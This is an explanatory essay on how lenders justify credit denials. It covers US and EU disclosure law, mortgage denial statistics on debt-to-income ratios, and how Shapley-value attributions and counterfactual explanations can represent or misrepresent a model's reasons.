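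According to the circular, a reason can also be true but too vague. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to disclose more than "purchasing history". That phrase alone would not tell her which purchases led to the cut. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced limits partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

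Some lawyers objected to the CFPB's circular. A commentary on JD Supra, which carries law firms' articles, objected that it seemed to depart from the official comments and from court decisions protecting lenders who relied on the sample forms. The objection is weaker where the reason on the form is wrong. The CFPB noted in the circular that, under an existing appendix to Regulation B, lenders do not satisfy the rule by ticking the closest factor if they actually used a different one.

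The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), dated May 12, along with many other guidance documents. These included a 2022 circular that had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB explained all the withdrawals together, saying that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it saw no strong case that anyone had relied on documents that were never binding. It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

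A larger change followed in 2026, when a final rule issued on April 22 removed the "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's page on Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under disparate-impact liability, a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that fell more heavily on a group such as Black applicants, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not meet as well. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

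The rule did not change adverse action notices. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the changes, lists them among the parts that remain untouched. Fair housing groups have sued in Washington to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC is one of the two organizations representing them.

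Lenders therefore have the same duty as before to give accurate reasons, but they have less guidance about what counts as accurate, and a federal agency is less inclined to check. Other federal regulators and the states can still act.

The end of the effects test also makes the notices more important. Black mortgage applicants have higher DTIs on average, so a lender with a strict DTI limit refuses more of them. Under the new text, as NCLC quotes it, a neutral criterion like this counts as discrimination only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favor or disadvantage people. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and that this mainly deters deliberate discrimination. It works only if the reasons are faithful, since otherwise a lender could refuse someone for her race and write "debt-to-income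 ratio". Even a faithful notice won't show why the lender chose to use DTI.

### Europe and Colorado

European law requires more explanation of how a decision was made. In case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

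The suggestion comes close to overwriting a field in Dana's file. "With a DTI of 39% the model would have approved you" gives her the direction and size of the effect, and an American lender can leave out both. But the European right that the court was interpreting applies only if the person asks, and many people won't.

Two other EU laws apply to credit decisions. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026, borrowers whose ability to repay is assessed automatically can ask a person at the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and can request a review. The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and provides a right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems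 from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Neither law specifies how to decide which elements are the main ones, so European lenders must choose a comparison group, as American lenders do.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much an AI system contributed to it, and what data the system used and where that data came from. Lawmakers have since revised the act, which now takes effect in January 2027. The 2024 requirement to disclose the AI system's role went beyond Regulation B, because an applicant can't learn from a list of factors whether a model made the decision or only advised the person who did.

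### How often lenders cite DTI

US mortgage lenders have to tell the government why they deny applications, so we can see how common Dana's reason is. García and Garriga found that DTI was the most common reason, accounting for 35% of denials. Lenders can list up to four reasons, and this figure counts only the first.

Enough refused applicants had high recorded DTI ratios to make the 35% believable. Among people applying in 2024 to buy a home to live in, the median DTI was 41% for all applicants and 48% for those refused, so about half of the refused applicants had ratios of 48% or more. The averages were 40.4% and 47.0%, which implies an average of about 39% for the people who got their loans.

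Individual letters are harder to judge. Half of the refused applicants had debt-to-income (DTI) ratios of 48% or less. Lenders refused 8% to 10% of applicants across the range from 20% to 50%, compared with more than 80% of those above 60%. A lender that cites a DTI of 45% may be telling the truth, because its limit may be stricter than most or it may accept such a ratio only from people with excellent credit. But the public records contain no credit scores, and nobody can use them to rerun an application with a different DTI.

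Lender B could cite DTI in every letter, and these records would appear to confirm most of them.

The records also show that a person's DTI can rise without her doing anything. Mortgage lenders include the new loan's payments in DTI, and those payments rise with interest rates. García and Garriga found that denials for DTI became significantly more common in 2022 and 2023, as the Federal Reserve raised rates. Someone with the same salary and the same debts could have got a mortgage in 2021 and been turned down for it two years later. The lender would be correct to give her high DTI as the reason, even though the cause was the rise in interest rates.

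### Why one cause stands out

She and the lender are answering different questions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* takes from social science the idea that people who ask "why did this happen?" usually mean "why did this happen rather than that?", often without stating the alternative. In its example, Elmo drinks water. "He was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he didn't have tea. "He hates tea" does the reverse.

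Dana might want to know why the lender refused her but approved her sister, who earns the same salary. If the sisters have equal debts and only Dana has many inquiries, the inquiries explain the difference, however high her DTI is. Or she might want to know why this lender refused her when another approved her, and the answer may be that this lender has a stricter limit. The lender's choice of comparison group determines which contrast its reason explains, but it has no duty to tell Dana which one, so she will read the reason as an answer to whatever question she had in mind.

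People also tend to pick out causes that are abnormal. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but we say the match caused it. Knobe and Fraser tested a version of this in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008). In their story, a university receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, leaving the receptionist without a pen when she needs to write down an important message. Both people contributed in the same way, but participants were much more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem.

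Like the oxygen in a fire, the lender's cut-off is a background cause. It helped cause the refusal, but it is the same for every applicant, so the letter focuses on Dana. Among her own characteristics, her debts are likely to stand out, since most people have heard that too much debt is bad, while many think it sensible to compare several lenders. A letter citing her DTI would therefore surprise her less than one citing inquiries, whether or not it was true.

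The comparison methods in Regulation B build in a similar preference because they select the factor on which the applicant scores furthest below other people. This is reasonable, but it makes the reason depend on those other people's scores. If everyone's debts grew until the applicants who barely passed averaged 40 points for DTI, Dana's gap on that factor would be zero, and a lender that updated its averages would drop DTI from her letter even though the model still gave her 40 points.

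Applicants can't easily notice any of this, because they see only one letter. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, showed people descriptions of automated decisions, including loan decisions, with different styles of explanation. Some explanations described how much each input had counted, for example, and others pointed to a similar past case. The style affected how fair people found the decision mainly when they could compare several styles. Participants judged imaginary cases rather than denials of their own loans.

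An older experiment suggests that the form of a reason can be enough to persuade people. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed. With twenty pages, only 24% agreed when given the empty reason, the same as with no reason. People evidently pay more attention when more is at stake, and a loan matters more than a place in a queue. But the people at the photocopier could recognize the empty reason if they thought about it, whereas Dana could not work out from her letter which fields the model used, however carefully she read it.

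### The story a reader supplies

In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel found that people who watched simple shapes move described the shapes as if they had feelings and intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg think readers do something similar with AI systems, supplying a purpose to make sense of the sequence of causes an explanation gives them. In a 2021 paper, they argue that an explanation can get the sequence right and still mislead if readers supply a purpose that doesn't fit.

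Their main example is a text classifier with two parts. A selector picks out some words from, say, a film review, and a predictor uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive. Researchers had regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation by design, because the predictor provably had no other input.

But the selector receives the whole text, so it can make the decision itself. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of an "interesting movie about the history of Iran" whose writer is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It then passes on "disappointed", which is enough for the predictor to reach the same verdict. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the verdict positive. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will think the system misjudged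 a mild complaint and won't suspect that it reacted to the name of a country.

A selector could also encode its answer in the positions of the words it selects, for instance by choosing words near the beginning of the text for one answer and near the end for another. To see whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. For one system that classified film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two systems that sorted news stories into four topics, it was right 41% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the answer, which no reader would expect, although the paper acknowledges that these results don't prove that the predictors used it.

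A bank could build the same problem into its lending. Suppose one program reads Dana's whole file and forwards a few lines to a second program, which decides. The first program has learned that the second always refuses people with a DTI of 45%, so it responds to her seven inquiries by forwarding only her DTI. If her file had shown two inquiries, it would have forwarded her steady salary instead, and she would have got the loan. The bank can truthfully write that the program that made the decision used only her DTI. Dana will think her debts led to the refusal, but the first program had already ensured it because of her inquiries.

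Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that an explanation accurately describe the causes of the decision, and that the system behave as readers of the explanation will assume it does. They call this combination aligned faithfulness. Because designers control the system but not the assumptions, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend starting from what people will assume and building the system to fit. A lender could instead change the explanation's wording until readers correctly assume how the system behaves.

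For the text classifiers, they reverse the order. The model first decides using the full text, then a selector picks out some words, and the system checks that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, because the model has already made it.

A lender could adapt the check by putting one of Dana's figures into an otherwise acceptable application. Lender A refuses any application with a DTI of 45%, so DTI passes the check. Lender B approves applicants whose only problem is a high DTI, so it would have to look for another reason. If the scorecard lender takes an applicant with the average points of those who just passed and substitutes any one of Dana's DTI, inquiries or card balances, the total falls below 200. All three therefore pass the check, and only her long credit history fails it. The check rules out reasons that played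 no part in the refusal, but the lender still needs a contrast to choose among the rest.

Tying faithfulness to readers' assumptions is difficult because readers differ. Applicants could read Dana's letter as a claim about the model, about their options or about the world. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the right assumptions depend on the task and on what people use the explanation for, so somebody has to decide which readings a lender is responsible for. It seems fair to start with a reading that most applicants share and that affects what they do next, such as the belief that lowering the ratio would help.

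The proposal gives weight to what people expect, but this differs from requiring plausibility because an aligned explanation doesn't have to persuade anyone. It has to give the reader a correct idea of what happened, so that she can judge for herself whether it was reasonable. If Lender B wrote honestly about the seven inquiries, Dana might well conclude that counting inquiries is a silly way to choose borrowers, and she would be objecting to something the lender had actually done.

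## Dividing the score among the applicant's inputs

A lender that gives two or three reasons for a refusal has ranked its model's inputs by how much each one contributed. On a scorecard this takes only subtraction, because every factor has its own points. In many newer models, the effect of a high debt-to-income ratio depends on the applicant's other inputs, so there are no separate points to compare. Feature attribution methods divide the model's score for one applicant among the inputs anyway. The best-known methods use the Shapley value, a formula the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

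### Averaging over the orders

Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have both a high DTI and many inquiries. It refuses Dana, who has both, and approves her neighbor, who has neither. We can see how each input affects the decision by copying Dana's entries into the neighbor's file one at a time. If we copy her DTI first, the decision changes only when we add her inquiries, so the inquiries seem fully responsible for the refusal. If we copy her inquiries first, DTI seems fully responsible. The Shapley value averages each input's effect over the two orders, so each input gets half.

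The answer also depends on which applicant the analyst compares Dana with. Dana's sister has the same debts but few inquiries, so a comparison with her attributes the whole refusal to Dana's inquiries. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an example with the same arithmetic. They point out that neither answer is wrong, because each is an answer to a different question.

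For any number of inputs *n*, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the file contains Dana's values for the inputs in *S*, and the second bracket is the change in that output when her value for input *i* is added. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With DTI, inquiries and card balances, there are six orders. DTI comes first in two, last in two, second after inquiries in one and second after card balances in one, so the four weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

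Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole difference between Dana's output and the starting point.
- Two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If one game is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. In a game that pays 1 if every member of a certain team is present and 0 otherwise, outsiders never make a difference, so they get nothing, and the members are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. Every other game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by some number, so the last condition determines everyone's share.

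On a scorecard, the order of the factors doesn't matter, because each factor earns the same points whatever else is in the file. When Dana is compared with the average applicant, Dana's Shapley values are the gaps in points that the scorecard lender calculated earlier. So for a simple scorecard, one of the comparisons that US regulators accept already gives Shapley values.

The calculation takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Twenty inputs have about a million possible combinations, and forty have more than a trillion, so software usually works from a sample. For models made of decision trees, which put an applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions, a method called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to get exact values quickly.

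### What to put in the blank

When an analyst compares Dana with a single person, the inputs Dana hasn't yet supplied keep that person's values. Analysts more often compare an applicant with the whole population, and must then decide what to put in a field they are treating as unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the field with many different values and averages the results. The two main methods take those values from different places.

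Conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub>]

Marginal: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>, *X*<sub>rest</sub>)]

If only Dana's DTI is known, the conditional method averages the model's output over people who also have a high DTI, and whose inquiries are therefore typical of applicants like her. The marginal method writes her DTI into everyone's file, leaves the other fields unchanged and averages over the whole population. This is the intervention on a field described earlier, so software often labels the resulting values "interventional". The conditional method corresponds to observing the sprinkler, and the marginal method to setting it. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent of one another.

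High DTIs and many inquiries usually go together among the applicants to Lenders A and B. Score a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. Lender B refuses half of all applicants, so the starting point is 0.5, and Dana's refusal leaves another 0.5 to divide:

| Known about Dana | *v*, conditional | *v*, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High DTI | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Many inquiries | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

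Under the conditional method, DTI adds 0.3 if it comes first, because B refuses 80% of people with a high DTI. It adds nothing if it comes second, because the inquiries already determine B's decision. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. Inquiries add 0.5 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, for an average of 0.35. Under the marginal method, DTI adds nothing in either order and inquiries get the full 0.5.

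The conditional method therefore gives DTI 30% of the credit for a refusal by a model that has no DTI field. It would also give DTI 0.15 toward refusal for an applicant with a high DTI and few inquiries, even though B approves that applicant.

The size of this error, if it is one, depends on the correlation between the inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional values for a linear model with two inputs. For Dana and Lender B, the formula gives the unused input half the correlation times the amount to be divided. The correlation between high DTI and many inquiries is 0.6 here and the amount is 0.5, so the unused input gets 0.15. If the two always occurred together, each input would get 0.25 under either lender's model, and no one could tell the lenders apart from a conditional explanation. A marginal explanation would still give everything to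 the input that each lender uses.

### An approximation that may have been right all along

SHAP is the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, they defined its values with the conditional expectation. That was hard to compute, so they assumed that the inputs were independent and used the marginal expectation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values better were making it worse.

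The marginal method intervenes on the algorithm's inputs because its proponents think the output should be explained that way. It therefore always assigns zero to an input that the model ignores.

Shapley's third condition doesn't guarantee this for the conditional method, because the condition applies to *v*, and in the conditional column of the table DTI raises *v* from 0.5 to 0.8. Shapley's theorem determines how to divide the credit only after somebody has chosen *v*. A vendor that defends its explanations by citing the theorem therefore doesn't answer the main question, which is how to choose *v*.

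Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods on linear models, where marginal values came much closer to each input's true contribution. But they defined the true contribution as the input's weight times its distance from the average. The marginal method computes exactly that for a linear model, so the experiment illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

Rozenfeld, who works at the US bank Capital One, goes further and calls the conditional method fundamentally flawed. If debt makes people apply for more credit, and everything DTI indicates about inquiries is counted toward DTI, then DTI gets 0.3 and inquiries get 0.2. If applying for credit instead leads people into debt, DTI gets 0 and inquiries get 0.5. These two assumptions are incompatible, but averaging their results gives the conditional values, 0.15 for DTI and 0.35 for inquiries. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats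 a correlation as causation in both directions.

That criticism of the number itself seems too harsh. An outsider who learns that Dana has a high DTI should raise the estimated chance that B refused her from 50% to 80%, regardless of the causal relationships. The conditional value fairly summarizes how informative her DTI is about the decision. It becomes false when the lender's letter presents it as an explanation of why she was refused.

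### Files that no applicant could have

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's output for applicants who could not exist. Suppose a model has separate fields for income, monthly payments and DTI. The marginal method puts Dana's DTI of 45% into the file of a man who earns $8,000 a month and pays $1,600 on his debts, although that income and those payments can only give a DTI of 20%. The training data contained no such file, so the model's output may reflect little more than how the software happens to extrapolate. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise this problem for any input calculated from other inputs.

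A dishonest lender could exploit the artificial applicant files that a common attribution tool pieces together to explain a model's decisions. Kumar and colleagues describe models that other researchers built to discriminate illegally against realistic applicants but behave differently on these files. The tool's explanations made the models look fair.

The objection matters little for Lender B, because all four combinations of DTI and inquiries occur among its applicants and its rule is too simple to need extrapolation. It matters more for large models trained on closely related inputs. How such a model would treat an impossible file is still a fact about the model, but it may be irrelevant to Dana.

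*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) proposes filling in unknown inputs as usual but excluding combinations that the data rule out. In its example, a model rejects a 35-year-old loan applicant. A standard SHAP method ranks his life stage as the main reason, with a value of 0.23, partly because it tests combinations in which a 35-year-old belongs to the "older" group. When combinations that violate the link between age and life stage are excluded, life stage gets a value of exactly zero and age ranks first.

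Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Anyone who knows the applicant's age learns nothing more from his life stage, so giving life stage a zero is accurate as a description of applicants. But the model has a separate life-stage field, and if its output responds to that field, the zero is misleading about the model. A lender that followed the corrected ranking could then leave out a factor that its system scored.

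Conditional values avoid impossible files, but the software has to estimate how every set of inputs relates to the rest, and errors in those estimates end up in the explanation. The results also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of an input changes every input's share. If an analyst explaining Lender B listed DTI twice, once as a percentage and once as a fraction, its combined share would rise from 0.15 to 0.2 and the share for inquiries would fall to 0.3. The marginal values would stay at 0 and 0.5. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal values a catch-22.

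### Explaining a model or learning from data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither method is right for every purpose. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model, as a bank must do for a rejected applicant, and conditional values for learning about the process that produced the data.

The paper illustrates the second purpose with measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and an invented drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The researchers trained a type of linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values did. The model sometimes keeps the wrong gene from a group, and the conditional method passes part of that gene's credit to correlated genes, which may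 include the right one.

This is useful to a biologist who can test the candidates in a laboratory. But a conditional value still isn't evidence of causation, since the method would pass credit to correlated genes in the same way even if none of them had any effect. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal values were more useful for the same task with a different type of model, which spreads its weights across correlated genes.

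For the first purpose, they trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They then took the inputs that each method ranked as adding most to the predicted risk and replaced them with their averages. This reduced the predicted risk far more when the inputs were ranked by marginal values. They present this as help for applicants, but the test edits one field at a time, so it supports only a claim about the model.

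The conditional method can credit inputs that the model doesn't use, which can help an auditor. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index isn't one of its inputs, but it gets a share of the credit when the analyst lists it, because it correlates with inputs the model does use. An auditor could likewise list race for a lending model that has no race field. A large conditional value would show that the model's decisions are related to race, though simpler statistics can show that too.

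### Letting one change lead to another

The marginal method changes one field and leaves the others alone, but in reality a change in one field can change others. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from the temperature. Marginal values explain the prediction for a 13°C day the same way in fall and winter, even though 13°C is cold for fall and warm for winter. The season affects rentals through the temperature, but marginal values give the season no credit because the model uses only the temperature.

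Causal Shapley values use a third definition:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub>)]

Janzing and colleagues apply "do" to the fields in the file, whereas Heskes and colleagues apply it to the true features, so the other features respond as they would in reality. If a person's DTI changes, her inquiries may change with it, and both changes affect the model's score. An input's share of the score therefore includes a direct part, from the model's use of that input, and an indirect part, from its effect on other inputs.

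To calculate this, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. The results for Dana and Lender B depend entirely on the graph. Suppose that each of these stories accounts for the whole correlation:

| Why high DTI and many inquiries go together | DTI | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Debt leads people to apply for more credit | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Applying for credit leads people into debt | 0 | 0.5 |
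| Insecure work leads to both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Debt and applications each lead to the other | 0.15 | 0.35 |

DTI's share of the score is entirely indirect because B's model has no DTI field. The causal values match the conditional ones when debt affects applications and the marginal ones when it doesn't. The four groups of applicants would look the same under every causal story, so nobody can tell from B's records which row is right. Heskes and colleagues offer a method for analysts who know only part of the graph, such as which features come before others, but someone still has to supply that part.

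A variant called asymmetric Shapley values uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If debt leads people to apply for credit, DTI always comes first and gets 0.3, while inquiries get 0.2. DTI would then be the top reason for Lender B's refusal, even though Lender B never looked at it. Heskes and colleagues note that people often blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, so this answer may feel natural. Regulation B would still forbid Lender B to list DTI as a reason in Dana's letter.

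### What each value can support

A nonzero marginal value for DTI supports the claim about the model, because it shows that the model responds to the DTI field in at least some files, though possibly not in Dana's. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with either a high DTI or many inquiries, and Dana has both. The lender refuses 60% of applicants, which leaves 0.4 to divide for Dana, and the marginal method gives each input 0.2. As with Alice at the Old Boys' Club Bank, no single change would get Dana approved, because her other input would still be enough to refuse her. The values credit both inputs fairly, but a lender has to test Dana's own file before it says that one of them made the difference.

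A marginal value of zero can also be misleading, because a model could count a high DTI against some people and in favor of others, and the effects could cancel out in the average.

A causal value comes closest to the claim about the applicant's options because it accounts for one change leading to another. But it depends on having the right causal graph, and it compares Dana with people whose finances have been different for some time. Even if debt does lead people to apply for credit, paying off a card this month won't remove the seven inquiries from her report. A causal value of 0.15 for DTI would mean that lower debts might have kept her out of this situation, but that doesn't help her now.

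A conditional value alone supports none of the three claims. It describes what refused applicants tend to have in common, so it is a correlational explanation, even when software displays it as a bar labeled "contribution".

Every version of this method divides the model's output without considering whether anyone defaults, so none of them can show that an input causes default. Sarpong and Commey describe a related measure, SAGE, that divides up a model's predictive accuracy, which does depend on real outcomes. But an input can also improve predictions because it is a proxy for a cause of default, without being a cause itself.

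### What the software computes

An analyst may not know which kind of value the software has produced. According to SHAP's documentation, the default setting for tree models computes marginal values if the user supplies a background dataset, such as a few hundred past applicants. Without one, it uses a "path-dependent" method. This default dates from version 0.47, released in March 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Two analysts who explain the same refusal by the same model can therefore get different answers because only one of them supplied a background dataset. The tree explainer in another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default.

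When an input is unknown, the path-dependent method weights each branch of the tree by the number of training cases that took it. Suppose B's model is a tree that splits only on whether the applicant has many inquiries, and half of the training cases went each way. If Dana's inquiries are unknown, the method gives a refusal probability of 0.5 whatever her DTI is, so DTI gets 0 and inquiries get 0.5.

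Adding a question about DTI at the top of the tree, with the inquiries question on both branches, doesn't change any of the lender's decisions. But 80% of the cases on the high-DTI branch have many inquiries. This changes the explanation, which now gives DTI 0.15 and inquiries 0.35.

Supporters of marginal values and supporters of conditional values both criticize the path-dependent method. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) takes the marginal expectation as the ideal and shows that the method can miss it when inputs are correlated, because earlier questions in the tree have already filtered the cases. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, prefer conditional values and say that the path-dependent method, which is meant to estimate them, is often severely biased. Their package offers several ways to estimate conditional values. It also offers causal and asymmetric values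 for users who can supply causal information. Almost all the other packages they reviewed compute only marginal values.

The software's output also depends on what it divides. For many tree models, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, the *z* of the toy model, instead of the probability or the decision. That choice can change how the inputs rank. For example, Dana scored 35 points less than the average person who just passed at the scorecard lender. Dividing this shortfall gives 20 points to inquiries, 15 to DTI, 8 to card balances and −8 to her long credit history. Dividing the refusal, scored as 1, gives 5/12 each to inquiries and DTI, 3/12 to card balances and −1/12 to credit history. Inquiries took off more points than DTI, but they get equal shares of the refusal because either was enough to bring the total below 200, even with her long credit history counting in her favor.

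### What to report with the numbers

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It includes the output being explained, the comparison population, the method for filling in unknown inputs, any grouping of inputs, checks on the attribution's quality, and the problems likely to affect it. For ordinary tabular data such as credit files, they advise reporting marginal values by default and discussing conditional ones where inputs have a built-in relationship. In their sample report for a credit model, they use 1,000 reference cases and warn that income and DTI are correlated.

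This is sensible advice for a lender, since Dana's letter is about the model. The warning about correlation could be more specific. DTI is calculated from income, so a lender that uses both should say whether its software kept them consistent.

Estimated values should come with a margin of error too. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two leading packages for conditional values provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and develops a method for measuring importance across a population. But a lender needs margins of error for each applicant's values. If sampling error could reverse the order of DTI and inquiries, the order in Dana's letter means little.

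Such margins of error don't cover the choice of model. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) studies models that divide their reliance among correlated inputs somewhat arbitrarily, so attributions vary between models that predict about equally well. Attributions become more stable when they are averaged across many different models. According to a proof the paper cites, switching to conditional values doesn't remove the instability when the inputs have equal effects.

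Averaging makes sense for a study of borrowers in general, where it doesn't matter which model came out of training, but it would be a mistake in a denial letter. Lenders A and B are equally accurate, and averaging their marginal values would give Dana's DTI and her inquiries equal responsibility for the denial, which is wrong for both lenders. If B's next model relied on DTI instead, the reason for refusing her would have changed, and her letter should change too.

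## What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to be different, for example, "With a DTI of 40%, you would have got the loan." Knowing an input's share of the refusal doesn't settle whether a different value would have got Dana the loan. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the case for counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand an automated decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and they argued that a company could make this possible without revealing how its model works.

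### The closest file the lender would approve

Many changes would reverse a refusal. Any of the lenders would approve Dana if she had no debts and no recent inquiries, but that is of little use to her. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that is enough. Their software starts from Dana's file *x* and searches for an altered file *x*′ that minimizes

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

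Here *f* is the model, *y*′ is the output she needs, and *d* is the distance between the altered file and the real one. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. The distance adds up the changes to all the inputs:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) puts the inputs on a common scale. Half of the people in the data are within one MAD of the median for input *k*. Minimizing a distance of this form tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

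The scale can determine which input appears in the explanation. If a lenient lender refuses only applicants who have both a high DTI and many inquiries, Dana needs to fix just one of them. She could lower her DTI from 45% to 40% or her inquiries from seven to five. With MADs of 8 percentage points and 2 inquiries, the distances are 5/8 and 2/2, so DTI appears in the explanation. If inquiry counts varied more among the other applicants, with a MAD of 4, the distance for inquiries would be 1/2 and they would appear instead, even though Dana and the lender's rule were unchanged.

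Barocas and colleagues object to this kind of scaling. An extra $5,000 of income might count as much as another year in the same job with one lender's data, but it might take $10,000 with a competitor's. They would rather measure a change by how much money, time or effort it would take the applicant. But that differs from person to person, and the lender doesn't know it.

An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that an unsuitable distance can produce odd results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and admission test scores, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance ignored differences in scale, some of the altered files had earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the MAD scaling, the search left grades alone and changed the test scores, but it also changed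 the race of the two Black students among the five examples to white.

That change showed that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. The explanations for the three white students didn't mention race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. If the lenient lender names only DTI, Dana's inquiries may still have affected the decision.

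### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A fact about an applicant is sufficient for a refusal if the lender refuses everyone it applies to, and necessary if the lender refuses nobody without it. The lenient lender refuses only applicants with both a high DTI and many inquiries, so each problem is necessary but not sufficient. A strict lender refuses anyone with either problem, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

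Both lenders refuse Dana. Correcting one of her two inputs would reverse the lenient lender's decision but not the strict lender's. Shapley values miss this difference when the comparison is with an applicant who has neither problem. Copying Dana's entries into that applicant's file gives these decisions:

| Entries copied from Dana | Lenient lender | Strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| None | approves | approves |
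| High DTI | approves | refuses |
| Many inquiries | approves | refuses |
| Both | refuses | refuses |

The lenient lender's decision changes when the second entry is added, and the strict lender's changes when the first is added, so each input gets a score of 0.5 at both lenders. Comparing Dana with all applicants instead gives each input 0.3 at the lenient lender and 0.2 at the strict one. These scores differ only because the lenient lender refuses 40% of applicants and the strict lender refuses 60%.

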